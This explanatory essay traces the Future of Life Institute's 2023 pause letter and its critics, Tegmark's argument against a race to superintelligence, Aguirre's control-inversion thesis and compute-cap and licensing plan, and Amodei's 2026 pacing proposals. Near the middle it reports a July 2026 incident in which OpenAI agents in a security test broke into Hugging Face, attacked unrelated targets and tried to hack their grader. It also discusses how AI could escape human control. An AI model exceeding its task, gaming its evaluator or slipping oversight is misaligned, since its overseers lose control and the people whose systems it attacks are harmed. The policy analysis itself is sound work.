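# The Future of Life Institute, Anthony Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, and the call to prohibit superintelligence

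## What is the Future of Life Institute, and what did its 2023 pause letter achieve?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organization that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. It is best known for its open letters. In March 2023 it asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and in October 2025 it called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Between the two letters, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, an essay on how governments could enforce such a limit.

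Five people founded FLI in March 2014, according to Wikipedia's article on the institute: the physicists Max Tegmark and Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the DeepMind researcher Viktoriya Krakovna, and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. FLI's *Our people* page lists the same five as its current board. Aguirre is president and chief executive, and Tegmark is chair. At the time of the 2023 letter, Tegmark was president and Aguirre was executive director.

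FLI's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, according to the Future of Life Institute's own *Finances* page. The same page says Elon Musk provided the seed money for an early program of research grants. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) at first described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor, which Reuters then corrected to "a major" donor. Buterin gave his money in 2021 without conditions, and part of it serves as an endowment. FLI did little fundraising in 2025 and drew on such reserves to help cover spending of $46.2 million, including $26.7 million in grants to other charities. It takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build AGI.

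FLI had been writing open letters for years before 2023. It coordinated the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, which Tegmark described to the US Senate as one of the earliest and most influential frameworks for governing AI. An earlier letter against autonomous weapons has 34,378 signatures on FLI's list of open letters, slightly more than the pause letter collected there.

### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds top human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An AGI could stand in for a very good chemist or programmer, while a superintelligence would be better than the best chemists and programmers at their own jobs.

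FLI's 2023 letter concerned only the training of AI models. Developers train a modern model by feeding it enormous amounts of text and other data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to improve its outputs. Running the model comes afterwards, when someone types a question and the finished system computes an answer.

Both activities take compute, the amount of calculation, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures a total, while FLOP/s (operations per second) measures speed, like miles and miles per hour. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.

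### What FLI asked for in March 2023

In the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the most capable model behind ChatGPT, eight days before the letter's date. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If companies did not agree to it quickly, FLI said, governments should impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue, as could the use of products already on the market.

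FLI argued that companies were racing to build systems that their own makers could not understand, predict or reliably control, and that unelected technology executives should not decide whether society runs that risk. It also wrote "That point is now" in response to OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit the growth of compute.

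The letter called on labs and independent experts to use the pause to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". At the same time, developers were to work with policymakers on new regulators, liability rules and tracking large pools of compute.

A reader could reasonably take FLI to want either a short delay or an open-ended stop. The letter asked for a six-month pause, but it also asked for safety beyond a reasonable doubt, a condition nobody knew how to meet in 2023. FLI conceded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the governance work would take longer than six months. Three weeks after the letter, it said the pause should last until companies had the protocols in place.

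FLI did not define "more powerful than GPT-4" either, as the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell pointed out to Reuters within days. FLI replied that total training compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover training runs above some threshold. It did not give a number, and could hardly have given an exact one, because OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. FLI relied on an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 used roughly eight times the compute of the next closest model and about 70 times that of GPT-3.

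That estimate appears in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), the policy paper FLI published on April 12 as a follow-up to the letter. *Policymaking in the Pause* expanded the letter's brief list of governance measures into seven recommendations for governments. FLI argued that regulators can monitor compute more easily than talent, data or algorithms, because they can measure it and only a few firms supply the advanced chips. It wanted governments to require a risk assessment before granting access to large amounts of AI compute, and it wanted chips with built-in software that could alert regulators to an unauthorized training run. It also proposed that accredited auditors certify high-risk systems before release, and that developers of general-purpose AI face strict liability, meaning they pay for harm even if they were not at fault. The other recommendations covered national AI agencies,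 leaks of models, safety research and AI-generated content. Governments could have adopted all seven without a pause, and Aguirre later built his own plan around compute and liability.

### The objections

Some of the angriest criticism came from people whose work FLI had cited. The first footnote of FLI's letter listed "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper on the harms of language models that Mitchell had co-written. She told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Her co-author Emily Bender called some of FLI's claims "unhinged". Another co-author, Timnit Gebru, had founded the research institute DAIR, which posted the group's response on its website as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. In it, they traced the harms of AI to the people and corporations that deploy it. They wanted regulators to concentrate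 on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) made the fullest version of this case in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed with FLI that misinformation, jobs and safety were the right topics, but argued that FLI had picked the speculative form of each. On misinformation, FLI worried about machines flooding the world with propaganda, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to the harm already caused by people trusting faulty output. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found errors in 41 of them. They also accused FLI of "criti-hype", criticism that helps the company selling a product by making the product sound more powerful than it is. Finally, they thought the technology was too cheap to contain, since a compressed version of Meta's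 LLaMA model, in the same class as GPT-3, already ran on a 2020 laptop.

The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms "are not mutually exclusive challenges", and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for US risk standards. On hype, it said that leading labs had made AGI their stated goal and that there was no known barrier to achieving it. The reply shows that FLI cared about present harms, but it does not answer the complaint that a pause in new training does nothing for people already hurt by existing models. The policy paper does better here, since audits and liability would apply to discrimination and faulty advice as much as to catastrophe. The laptop example is weaker than it looks, because it shows that older models spread quickly, whereas FLI wanted to stop the next and largest ones, which only a few companies could afford to train. But it does suggest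 that any fixed compute limit would become less effective as developers learned to do more with less.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned about superhuman AI for some twenty years, refused to sign for the opposite reason. He argued in TIME that the danger lies in AI smarter than people, that such a system would most likely kill everyone if built under anything like current conditions, and that researchers would get no second attempt if the first one failed. He thought making superhuman AI safe could easily take thirty years, so a six-month pause would not be enough. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries, and a ceiling on training compute that would fall as algorithms became more efficient. He also wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, even at some risk of nuclear retaliation.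 FLI's FAQ contains no direct reply to him. It comes closest in expressing the hope that a pause would "help channel the political will" for slower measures, which would do little to satisfy someone who shares Yudkowsky's premises.

Other critics doubted that a pause would be workable or wise. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The deep-learning pioneer Andrew Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" (Fortune, 2023). He saw no realistic way to carry it out without government enforcement, and he thought governments would set a terrible precedent by halting technologies they do not understand. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, accepted the need for regulation but not for a moratorium (Fortune, 2023).

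The Future of Life Institute responded to the worry about rivals by arguing that nobody wins by building an uncontrollable system, and that six months "is not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". Only the first point still applies to a longer pause, because a stop that lasts until systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt might last for years, giving rivals time to catch up. FLI needed a stronger argument about China, which Tegmark later supplied.

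### Why people signed

FLI staff wrote the letter after consulting the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. They included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Someone shared the letter before FLI was ready, and false names got onto the list of signers. FLI now counts 31,810 signatures.

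In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) tried to find out what the letter's signers wanted. The two MIT students, who did the work for a course, emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. (They put total signatures above 50,000, but FLI's figure is safer.) Almost none of their respondents had much hope of a six-month pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Most respondents did not share the letter's apocalyptic fears and talked instead about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

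They did agree that AI development was moving too fast, and they signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. The neuroethicist Peter Reiner, who had developers in mind, thought that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious". None of them would leave AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how much to restrict it. One did not want OpenAI to stop its work, while a few raised the idea of controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

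The sample is small and includes only people who chose to reply, so it cannot show what share of the 31,810 signers thought the same. The replies are still awkward for both sides, because FLI could not treat each expert signature as a vote for a pause. Its critics had called the letter a distraction, even though many experts signed it because of the same harms the critics cared about.

### What happened afterwards

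No laboratory paused. Goudarzi (2023) reported that on May 30, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement with more than 350 others, ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They did not offer to stop anything. The Future of Life Institute (2023) complained the same day that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown".

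Musk had incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. He announced it in July and went on to compete directly with OpenAI. Some people had already suspected him of wanting to hold back a competitor. Tegmark had told Reuters that this charge was "quite hilarious" and that Musk had no role in drafting the letter. The announcement of xAI made the suspicion about Musk more plausible, but it is little evidence about the motives of FLI or the academics who also signed.

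FLI has claimed that the letter had a large influence. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) said the letter "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk" and listed congressional hearings, White House meetings, a stronger draft of the EU's AI Act and polls showing public concern. Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024) added President Biden's executive order on AI, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act.

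The attention the letter drew is easy to document. Within about ten days, Google's current and former chief executives had both taken public positions on a pause, and the major news outlets were covering the dispute. The letter's effect on policy is harder to show, because all of those government actions also followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would have alarmed governments anyway. The AI Act was already in draft when FLI published its policy paper, which cites it. A poll taken after the letter can't show that the letter changed anyone's mind without an earlier poll for comparison. The most specific claim, that UNESCO used the letter to press its member states on AI ethics, rests only on FLI's own FAQ. The letter probably sped up a debate that was coming anyway, but nobody has measured by how much.

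Marcus, who had signed the letter, was blunter in September 2023. He saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action", and no new laws. By March 2024, Aguirre wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up. He concluded that they were committed primarily to speed and their own competitive advantage, and that lawmakers would therefore have to impose safety from outside.

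## Why does Max Tegmark think that no country can win a race to superintelligence?

In October 2024, Tegmark made the argument about China that FLI's letter had lacked. He wrote that nobody can win a race to AGI because whoever finishes first will lose control of what they have built. He was replying to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had proposed that same month that democracies race and win.

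### The entente strategy

Amodei made the proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, in a passage that Tegmark (2024) quotes in *The Hopium Wars*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI, even if only temporarily, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that backed its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off taking the same offer than fighting a superior opponent. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", with democracies keeping the advantage they had when the Soviet Union fell. He and the RAND Corporation, a US policy research organization, call this the entente strategy.

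There is a serious fear behind the argument for racing. Anthropic argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, which has limited their reach. Powerful AI might remove that limit, and a dictatorship that led in AI might then never fall. Someone who believes this can support racing without thinking it is safe, because they think losing would be worse.

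### Tegmark's argument

Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one wins, unlike an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser. He thinks this describes the race to AGI because people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

Tegmark relied on forecasts for his claim that AGI is close. Ten years earlier, most AI researchers had thought that something like GPT-4 was decades away. By 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a weak form of AGI for 2027, and researchers as different as Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun considered AGI likely within five to fifteen years. Tegmark's argument required only that AGI come before a way to control it, whatever the exact date.

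Tegmark described two traditional approaches to controlling a system smarter than its developers. One is to constrain it, for instance by proving mathematically what its software can and cannot do. The other is to align it, which means giving it goals that match humanity's interests and that survive as the system improves itself. He thought companies were mostly doing something much narrower, training language models not to say harmful things, and compared this to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expected the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling such hybrids barely counted as a field. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan.

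The weakest part of Tegmark's argument is his forecast that control will come too late. His research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, so his pessimism deserves some weight, but the lack of a published plan in 2024 could not show that nobody would find one. One commenter also objected to his evidence that AI systems already deceive people, saying that in two of Tegmark's examples the developers had not tried to prevent deception.

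Tegmark notes that Amodei and other supporters of the entente agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, but predict that they will keep control of theirs. (A few people, such as the AI researcher Richard Sutton, would welcome AI as humanity's successor, though Tegmark suspects they would lose a global referendum.) Tegmark thinks the entente would make control harder to keep, because if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners on safety to get ahead.

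Tegmark concludes that the United States and China each have a selfish reason to stop at "tool AI", controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. No government gains by letting a domestic company build something that overthrows it. Each country would therefore set national safety standards for AI, as both already do for medicines and aircraft, and AGI would stay off the market until its makers could quantify the risk. Jet engine makers already have to do this, and their engines fail at a rate below 0.0001% per hour. The two countries would coordinate only afterwards, by harmonizing their rules and pressing all other countries to adopt them.

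### Why the winner might not hold the power

In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre (2025) argues that on the current path, no leader in the race will manage to control a superintelligence, however well funded. This goes further than Tegmark's argument, which a supporter of the entente could say shows only that control is difficult. Aguirre says that humans have meaningful control of a system if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behavior, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why people could not have this control over a superintelligence.

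One reason is that control is adversarial. People must restrain something faster and more strategic than they are, and they eventually lose, no matter what restrictions they start with. Another is the difference in speed, complexity and depth of thought, which Aguirre thinks would defeat control even if the system were perfectly aligned. He asks the reader to imagine a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of her company. While she sleeps for eight hours, 400 hours pass for the company, or ten ordinary working weeks. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) describes how the staff, with the best of intentions, find ways to route decisions around her because waiting for her would bring everything to a halt. The last reason is that companies and governments that hand more decisions to AI move faster than those that don't, so competition pushes them to delegate more and weakens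 whatever controls exist. Aguirre concludes that such systems would absorb power instead of granting it.

The point about perfect alignment is a particular problem for the entente, which is counting on AI for military superiority and so needs a system that obeys. An aligned superintelligence might treat people very well without taking orders from any of them, though that would still be a fine result for humanity.

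AI Impacts, a research group, lists the counterargument that people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks and makes many decisions for them, and it does not seem to disempower them. This is a fair point about chess programs and navigation apps, but it is weaker for a system that can plan across every domain at once, which is the case Aguirre has in mind. Aguirre allows that developers might reach controlled superintelligence by building formally verified systems and expanding them gradually, though he says this would take a near-complete reversal of current practice. Clark, who works at Anthropic, called the slow-executive analogy "quite persuasive" and thought arguments like Aguirre's were getting harder to rebut.

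### What if China does not stop?

A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* asked Tegmark what would make him accept an entente. The commenter imagined compelling evidence that China's leaders wanted AGI as quickly as possible and had worse safety plans than the Americans, and asked whether Tegmark would then choose for the United States to try to get there first or to hold back and hope that China changed course.

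Tegmark did not choose. He replied that each country would abstain from building superintelligence out of self-interest, not because of an agreement, since the Chinese Communist Party has no more wish to be disempowered than the US government does. He thought leaders had not acted on this interest yet because a well-funded campaign of wishful thinking had kept them from understanding it. This explains why China should stop, but the commenter had asked what to do if it doesn't, which could happen because governments have misjudged their own interests before.

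An illustration with invented numbers makes the disagreement clearer. Say that winning the race and keeping control is worth 100 to a country, that joint restraint is worth 60, and that loss of control is worth −1000 to everyone. Take a country that is certain to win, and let *p* be its chance of keeping control. Racing is then worth

100*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) = 1100*p* − 1000,

which exceeds 60 only if *p* is above 1060/1100, or about 96%. At a 90% chance of control, racing is worth −10, so even a certain winner should prefer joint restraint.

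Now suppose the rival will build superintelligence regardless. Joint restraint is then impossible, and a country that holds back has to live with the rival's system. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 if the rival keeps control of the system. If the chance of keeping control is the same whoever builds, racing and holding back carry the same risk of −1000. When control is kept, the country gets 100 if it raced and 0 if it held back, so racing is better whenever the chance of control is above zero.

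That result assumes that racing doesn't make control less likely, but Tegmark thinks it does. If the chance of control is 50% when the country holds back, racing is no longer worthwhile if it lowers that chance below about 45%. The answer also depends on how bad the rival's victory would be. Someone who expects it to bring a permanent dictatorship might value it at −500 instead of 0, and would then race even if that cut the chance of control from 50% to 23%. Another commenter on Tegmark's post thought this was the main source of disagreement, and suspected that Amodei considers lasting authoritarianism much more likely than Tegmark does.

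Verification matters for the same reason. If the chance of controlling superintelligence is 90%, each country would rather stop if the other stops, but would rather race if the other races. A government can hold back if it can check on its rival, perhaps through the AI chips themselves as Aguirre proposes, but it may race out of fear if it can't.

An overwhelming lead could itself provoke a conflict. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, cites a warning from the research group FP Analytics that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A third strategy, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would use this danger as a deterrent, with each power ready to sabotage any rival project that came close to superintelligence. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*,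 explains that such a threat could be credible because a state about to face a rival's superintelligence can't know what it will be up against, so it has a strong reason to act first.

### What Amodei changed in 2026

In October 2025 Tegmark divided AI safety advocates into two camps. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and want their own company or country to build it first and safely. People in Camp B think nobody should race to it. Tegmark said that people in Camp A tend to favor voluntary commitments, while those in Camp B want binding standards like those for medicines. Members of both camps, including Amodei, had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but Tegmark said that none of the heads of the leading US labs accepted his invitation to sign FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence.

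Within a year, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He still thought that FLI's 2023 letter had made little sense, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he argued that by September 2026 models had become capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that even an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. This is the best argument for having a lead, since a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety.

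He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Amodei's account, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that within six to twelve months a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet.

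The break-in supports Tegmark's claim that AI capabilities are advancing faster than people's ability to control them. One of the best-funded developers in the world could not keep its agents to the task it had set them, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents occurred at other companies, including his own. The break-in does not show that control is impossible, because these agents were not superintelligent and better isolation and monitoring might have stopped them. But stopping such agents would be little evidence that superintelligence can be controlled, because Aguirre is worried about systems that can outthink the people who monitor them.

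Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators access like that of employees, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that included a speed limit on using new models to build the next ones. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

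In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reported that Altman and Musk responded favorably to the September plan. Karpf also pointed out that the plan came from the company then winning the race. Still, a developer that asks for binding law and slows its own training has moved somewhat away from Tegmark's description of Camp A.

Amodei has changed his position on China much less. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and still says that authoritarian states must not be first to build powerful AI. In a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Amodei says that American companies may slow down, but only as much as their lead over China allows. He also wants to keep the export controls on chips and crack down on unauthorized distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a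 rival's. Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that the same AI would obey Beijing. Tegmark makes the same complaint. It is slightly unfair, because Amodei says that Chinese projects might lose control of their systems, and that they could dominate democracies militarily if they kept control. But he gives no argument that American companies will do better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly criticizes Amodei for asserting, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

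### How far behind is China?

If American companies may slow down only by the length of their lead, a short lead leaves them little time to do so. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes their research lead as a few months. In July, Anthropic warned that Chinese companies were rapidly closing the gap through distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

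The gap in computing capacity is much wider. Parrack puts the American advantage at about nine to one and considers it more important than the lead in research. As AI systems take over more of the research, a country with more compute can run more of these systems and more experiments, and can put more AI workers into its economy and military. Parrack therefore thinks that pacing might slow the United States only slightly overall, or not at all. He adds that the advantage could shrink, for instance if China pooled its compute and American companies could not, or if export controls failed. The future of those controls is uncertain. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes US policy as caught between bargaining with China and strict enforcement, and expects an outcome somewhere in the middle.

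A few months is much less than the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain. Unless the compute advantage can make up the difference, he needs China to slow down too, and his commitment to keeping the American lead makes that harder to achieve. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington will have to use threats to get a mutual one.

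The United States and China have cooperated a little. In September 2026 the Trump administration, which rejects international governance of AI, took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but this falls far short of a verified limit on what either country may build. Two years after Tegmark said that self-interest would lead both governments to stop at tools, neither has done so. He could answer that their leaders still don't understand the danger, but he could say that however long they kept racing.

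## How would Aguirre's plan keep AGI and superintelligence from being built?

In March 2025, a year after concluding that lawmakers would have to impose safety on AI companies, Aguirre published *Keep the Future Human*, a plan for doing so. It grew out of his paper *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), which he first posted in November 2023. The plan is his own and not FLI's official position, although he says the two are compatible.

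Aguirre wants governments to keep companies from building AGI and superintelligence while other AI development continues, which he calls closing the gates. He would ban superintelligence outright by limiting compute, which outsiders can measure. AGI is harder to ban because people will never all agree on whether a given system counts as one, so he would make companies legally responsible for whatever an AGI does and require a license before they train one. In principle, a company that could prove its AGI safe would be allowed to build it.

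### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre starts from the usual definition of AGI but adds a second one, in which the letters stand for autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the real world, without much human oversight. A system that someone could easily modify to do this also counts. A system is strongly general if it handles many kinds of task, including some it wasn't trained for, and can learn new ones. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, which for a general system means a broad range of tasks. AGI has all three properties, a combination that Aguirre said only humans had in 2025.

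Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A self-driving car acts on its own and may drive very well, but it can only drive. A brilliant question-answering system that cannot act leaves the decisions to people, and a personal assistant that can act but isn't very clever is unlikely to outwit anyone. He compares systems that lack one of the three to a chainsaw, which is dangerous but controllable, and AGI to a pet tiger.

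### Counting and capping compute

In *How to not build AGI* (2025), the chapter that contains the plan, Aguirre compares advanced AI chips to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and very hard to make. Anyone can copy software across a border in seconds, but one company, TSMC, makes the vast majority of these chips, using machines that only one other company, ASML, knows how to build.

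Aguirre would first require companies to tell a regulator how much compute they used to train and run any model above 10²⁵ FLOP in total or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in speed, roughly the speed of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Good-faith quarterly estimates would be enough at first. Later, each output would carry a cryptographically signed total of the compute used. The EU's AI Act already places requirements on general-purpose models above the same 10²⁵ FLOP, as Kumar and Manning (2025) note in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*.

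The hard limits are a hundred times higher, at 10²⁷ FLOP for the total compute behind any output and 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the speed at which a system runs. Aguirre set the cap on total compute above what any system at the time had used in training. GPT-4 had taken an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fiftieth of the cap. A cluster running at the speed cap would reach the total cap in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

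The speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is meant to keep AI from thinking so much faster than people that nobody can supervise it. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to produce text as fast as a person thinks, so under the cap it could run at some 30,000 times that speed. But newer models do far more calculation on each problem. He estimates that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 would have needed around 10²⁰ FLOP/s to solve a set of abstract puzzles as quickly as a competent person. The cap would therefore have held o3 to roughly human speed on hard problems, though more efficient successors could go faster.

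Aguirre counts compute much more broadly than companies do. For each output, he would add up every calculation that could have changed it, including data preparation, training, fine-tuning and running the model. If another AI system supplied some of the input, its compute counts too, and so does the compute behind that system's inputs, back to the point where a human made a significant change. A small model that learned from the outputs of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would therefore start with a count of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a company could not use distillation to avoid the cap. Failed training runs don't count if a human decided to discard them.

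### How chips could enforce the limits

Aguirre wants AI chips to have the same kind of security as modern phones, which already block unapproved software and let their owners lock them remotely after a theft. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign messages to a "governor", which by default would be the company that sold the chip.

The governor could check a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that returns a signed message within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the governor. The governor could also license a small amount of compute at a time, and switch a model off by withholding the next license. Each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit the size of clusters. Companies or countries could share control if each license needed approval from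 several governors.

Aguirre gives an example of how governments could introduce all this in four steps:

1. The US executive branch tells companies to stop any training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. This covers companies that are based in the United States, do business there or use chips made there.
2. Within about a year, a US agency registers all training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and chipmakers add the controls. Clusters above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s need regular permission from a governor.
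3. The United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Members restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stay out.
4. Chips report their use directly to the agency. The members agree on compute limits, which become law in each country, and the agency can later lower or raise them.

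Tegmark did not say what the United States should do if China refused to stop, but Aguirre does. In the first step of his plan, the United States warns other countries that it may lift its own pause if they don't take similar measures. This makes it less risky for the United States to go first, but it also means that the plan fails if China refuses. Aguirre accepts that both countries must first decide for themselves not to build superintelligence.

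Aguirre concedes that the scheme would look a lot like nationalizing computation and that people would raise privacy objections. He replies that governors would need to see only how much compute a company uses, not its data or models, and that only a few large companies would face any requirements.

### Liability and licenses

Ordinarily, a victim seeking damages has to show that someone was at fault. Aguirre thinks this would be very difficult with AI, because nobody fully understands how the systems work and many firms contribute to each one. Companies that build or host AGI would instead face strict liability, the standard that US law applies to wild animals and explosives. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover all the damages from any one responsible firm and leave the firms to divide the bill. Executives and board members would be personally liable for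 gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, since Aguirre doesn't expect fines to deter large companies.

A developer could return to ordinary liability through a safe harbor. To qualify, it would need a regulator or accredited auditor to approve a safety case showing that its system is weak, narrow, passive, or guaranteed to be safe and controllable. Developers of small systems would only need to supply credible estimates of compute below a threshold at least ten times lower than the caps.

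Liability could be put in place quickly, because legislators could clarify it without first writing detailed technical standards. By contrast, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Aguirre would let judges halt dangerous projects in advance, but he accepts that liability is ultimately the wrong mechanism for preventing large-scale risks. For those, he wants a licensing system with five tiers.

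| Tier | Which systems | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in autonomy, generality and intelligence | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one of them | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Government approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, human control and a kill switch that nobody can remove |
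| 4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the cap | Prohibited unless an international agreement lifts the cap |

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts protein shapes, belongs in tier 1 because it is narrow and takes no actions, though it performs at an expert level. GPT-4 is also in tier 1, since Aguirre classes it as general but neither autonomous nor expert. GPT-4 took about 100,000 times as much compute as AlphaFold, so a regulator who looked only at compute would treat the two very differently.

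Claude Mythos Preview, a software agent from 2026, almost certainly belongs in tier 3. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the evaluation group METR found it able to work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure, which is strong autonomy by any reasonable reading. The model is also general, and Aguirre already counted o3 as strongly intelligent in 2025. Under the plan, Anthropic would have needed government approval before training Mythos Preview, and would have had to guarantee before release that people could control it. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI could hardly have guaranteed that for its own agents.

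### Do the caps still work?

Aguirre admits that better algorithms will weaken any fixed cap on compute. He cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance at image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year, and writes that if the most capable AI followed the same trend, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". The trend now looks faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models over time, and estimates gains of about sixfold a year.

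To keep ruling out the same level of capability over the 1.75 years from March 2025 to December 2026, governments would have had to divide the cap by about 5 (2.5¹·⁷⁵) or about 23 (6¹·⁷⁵). The cap would now be 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the slower estimate and about 4 × 10²⁵ on the faster one. At the faster rate, governments would have to halve it about every five months, and by around May 2027 it would equal what GPT-4 used.

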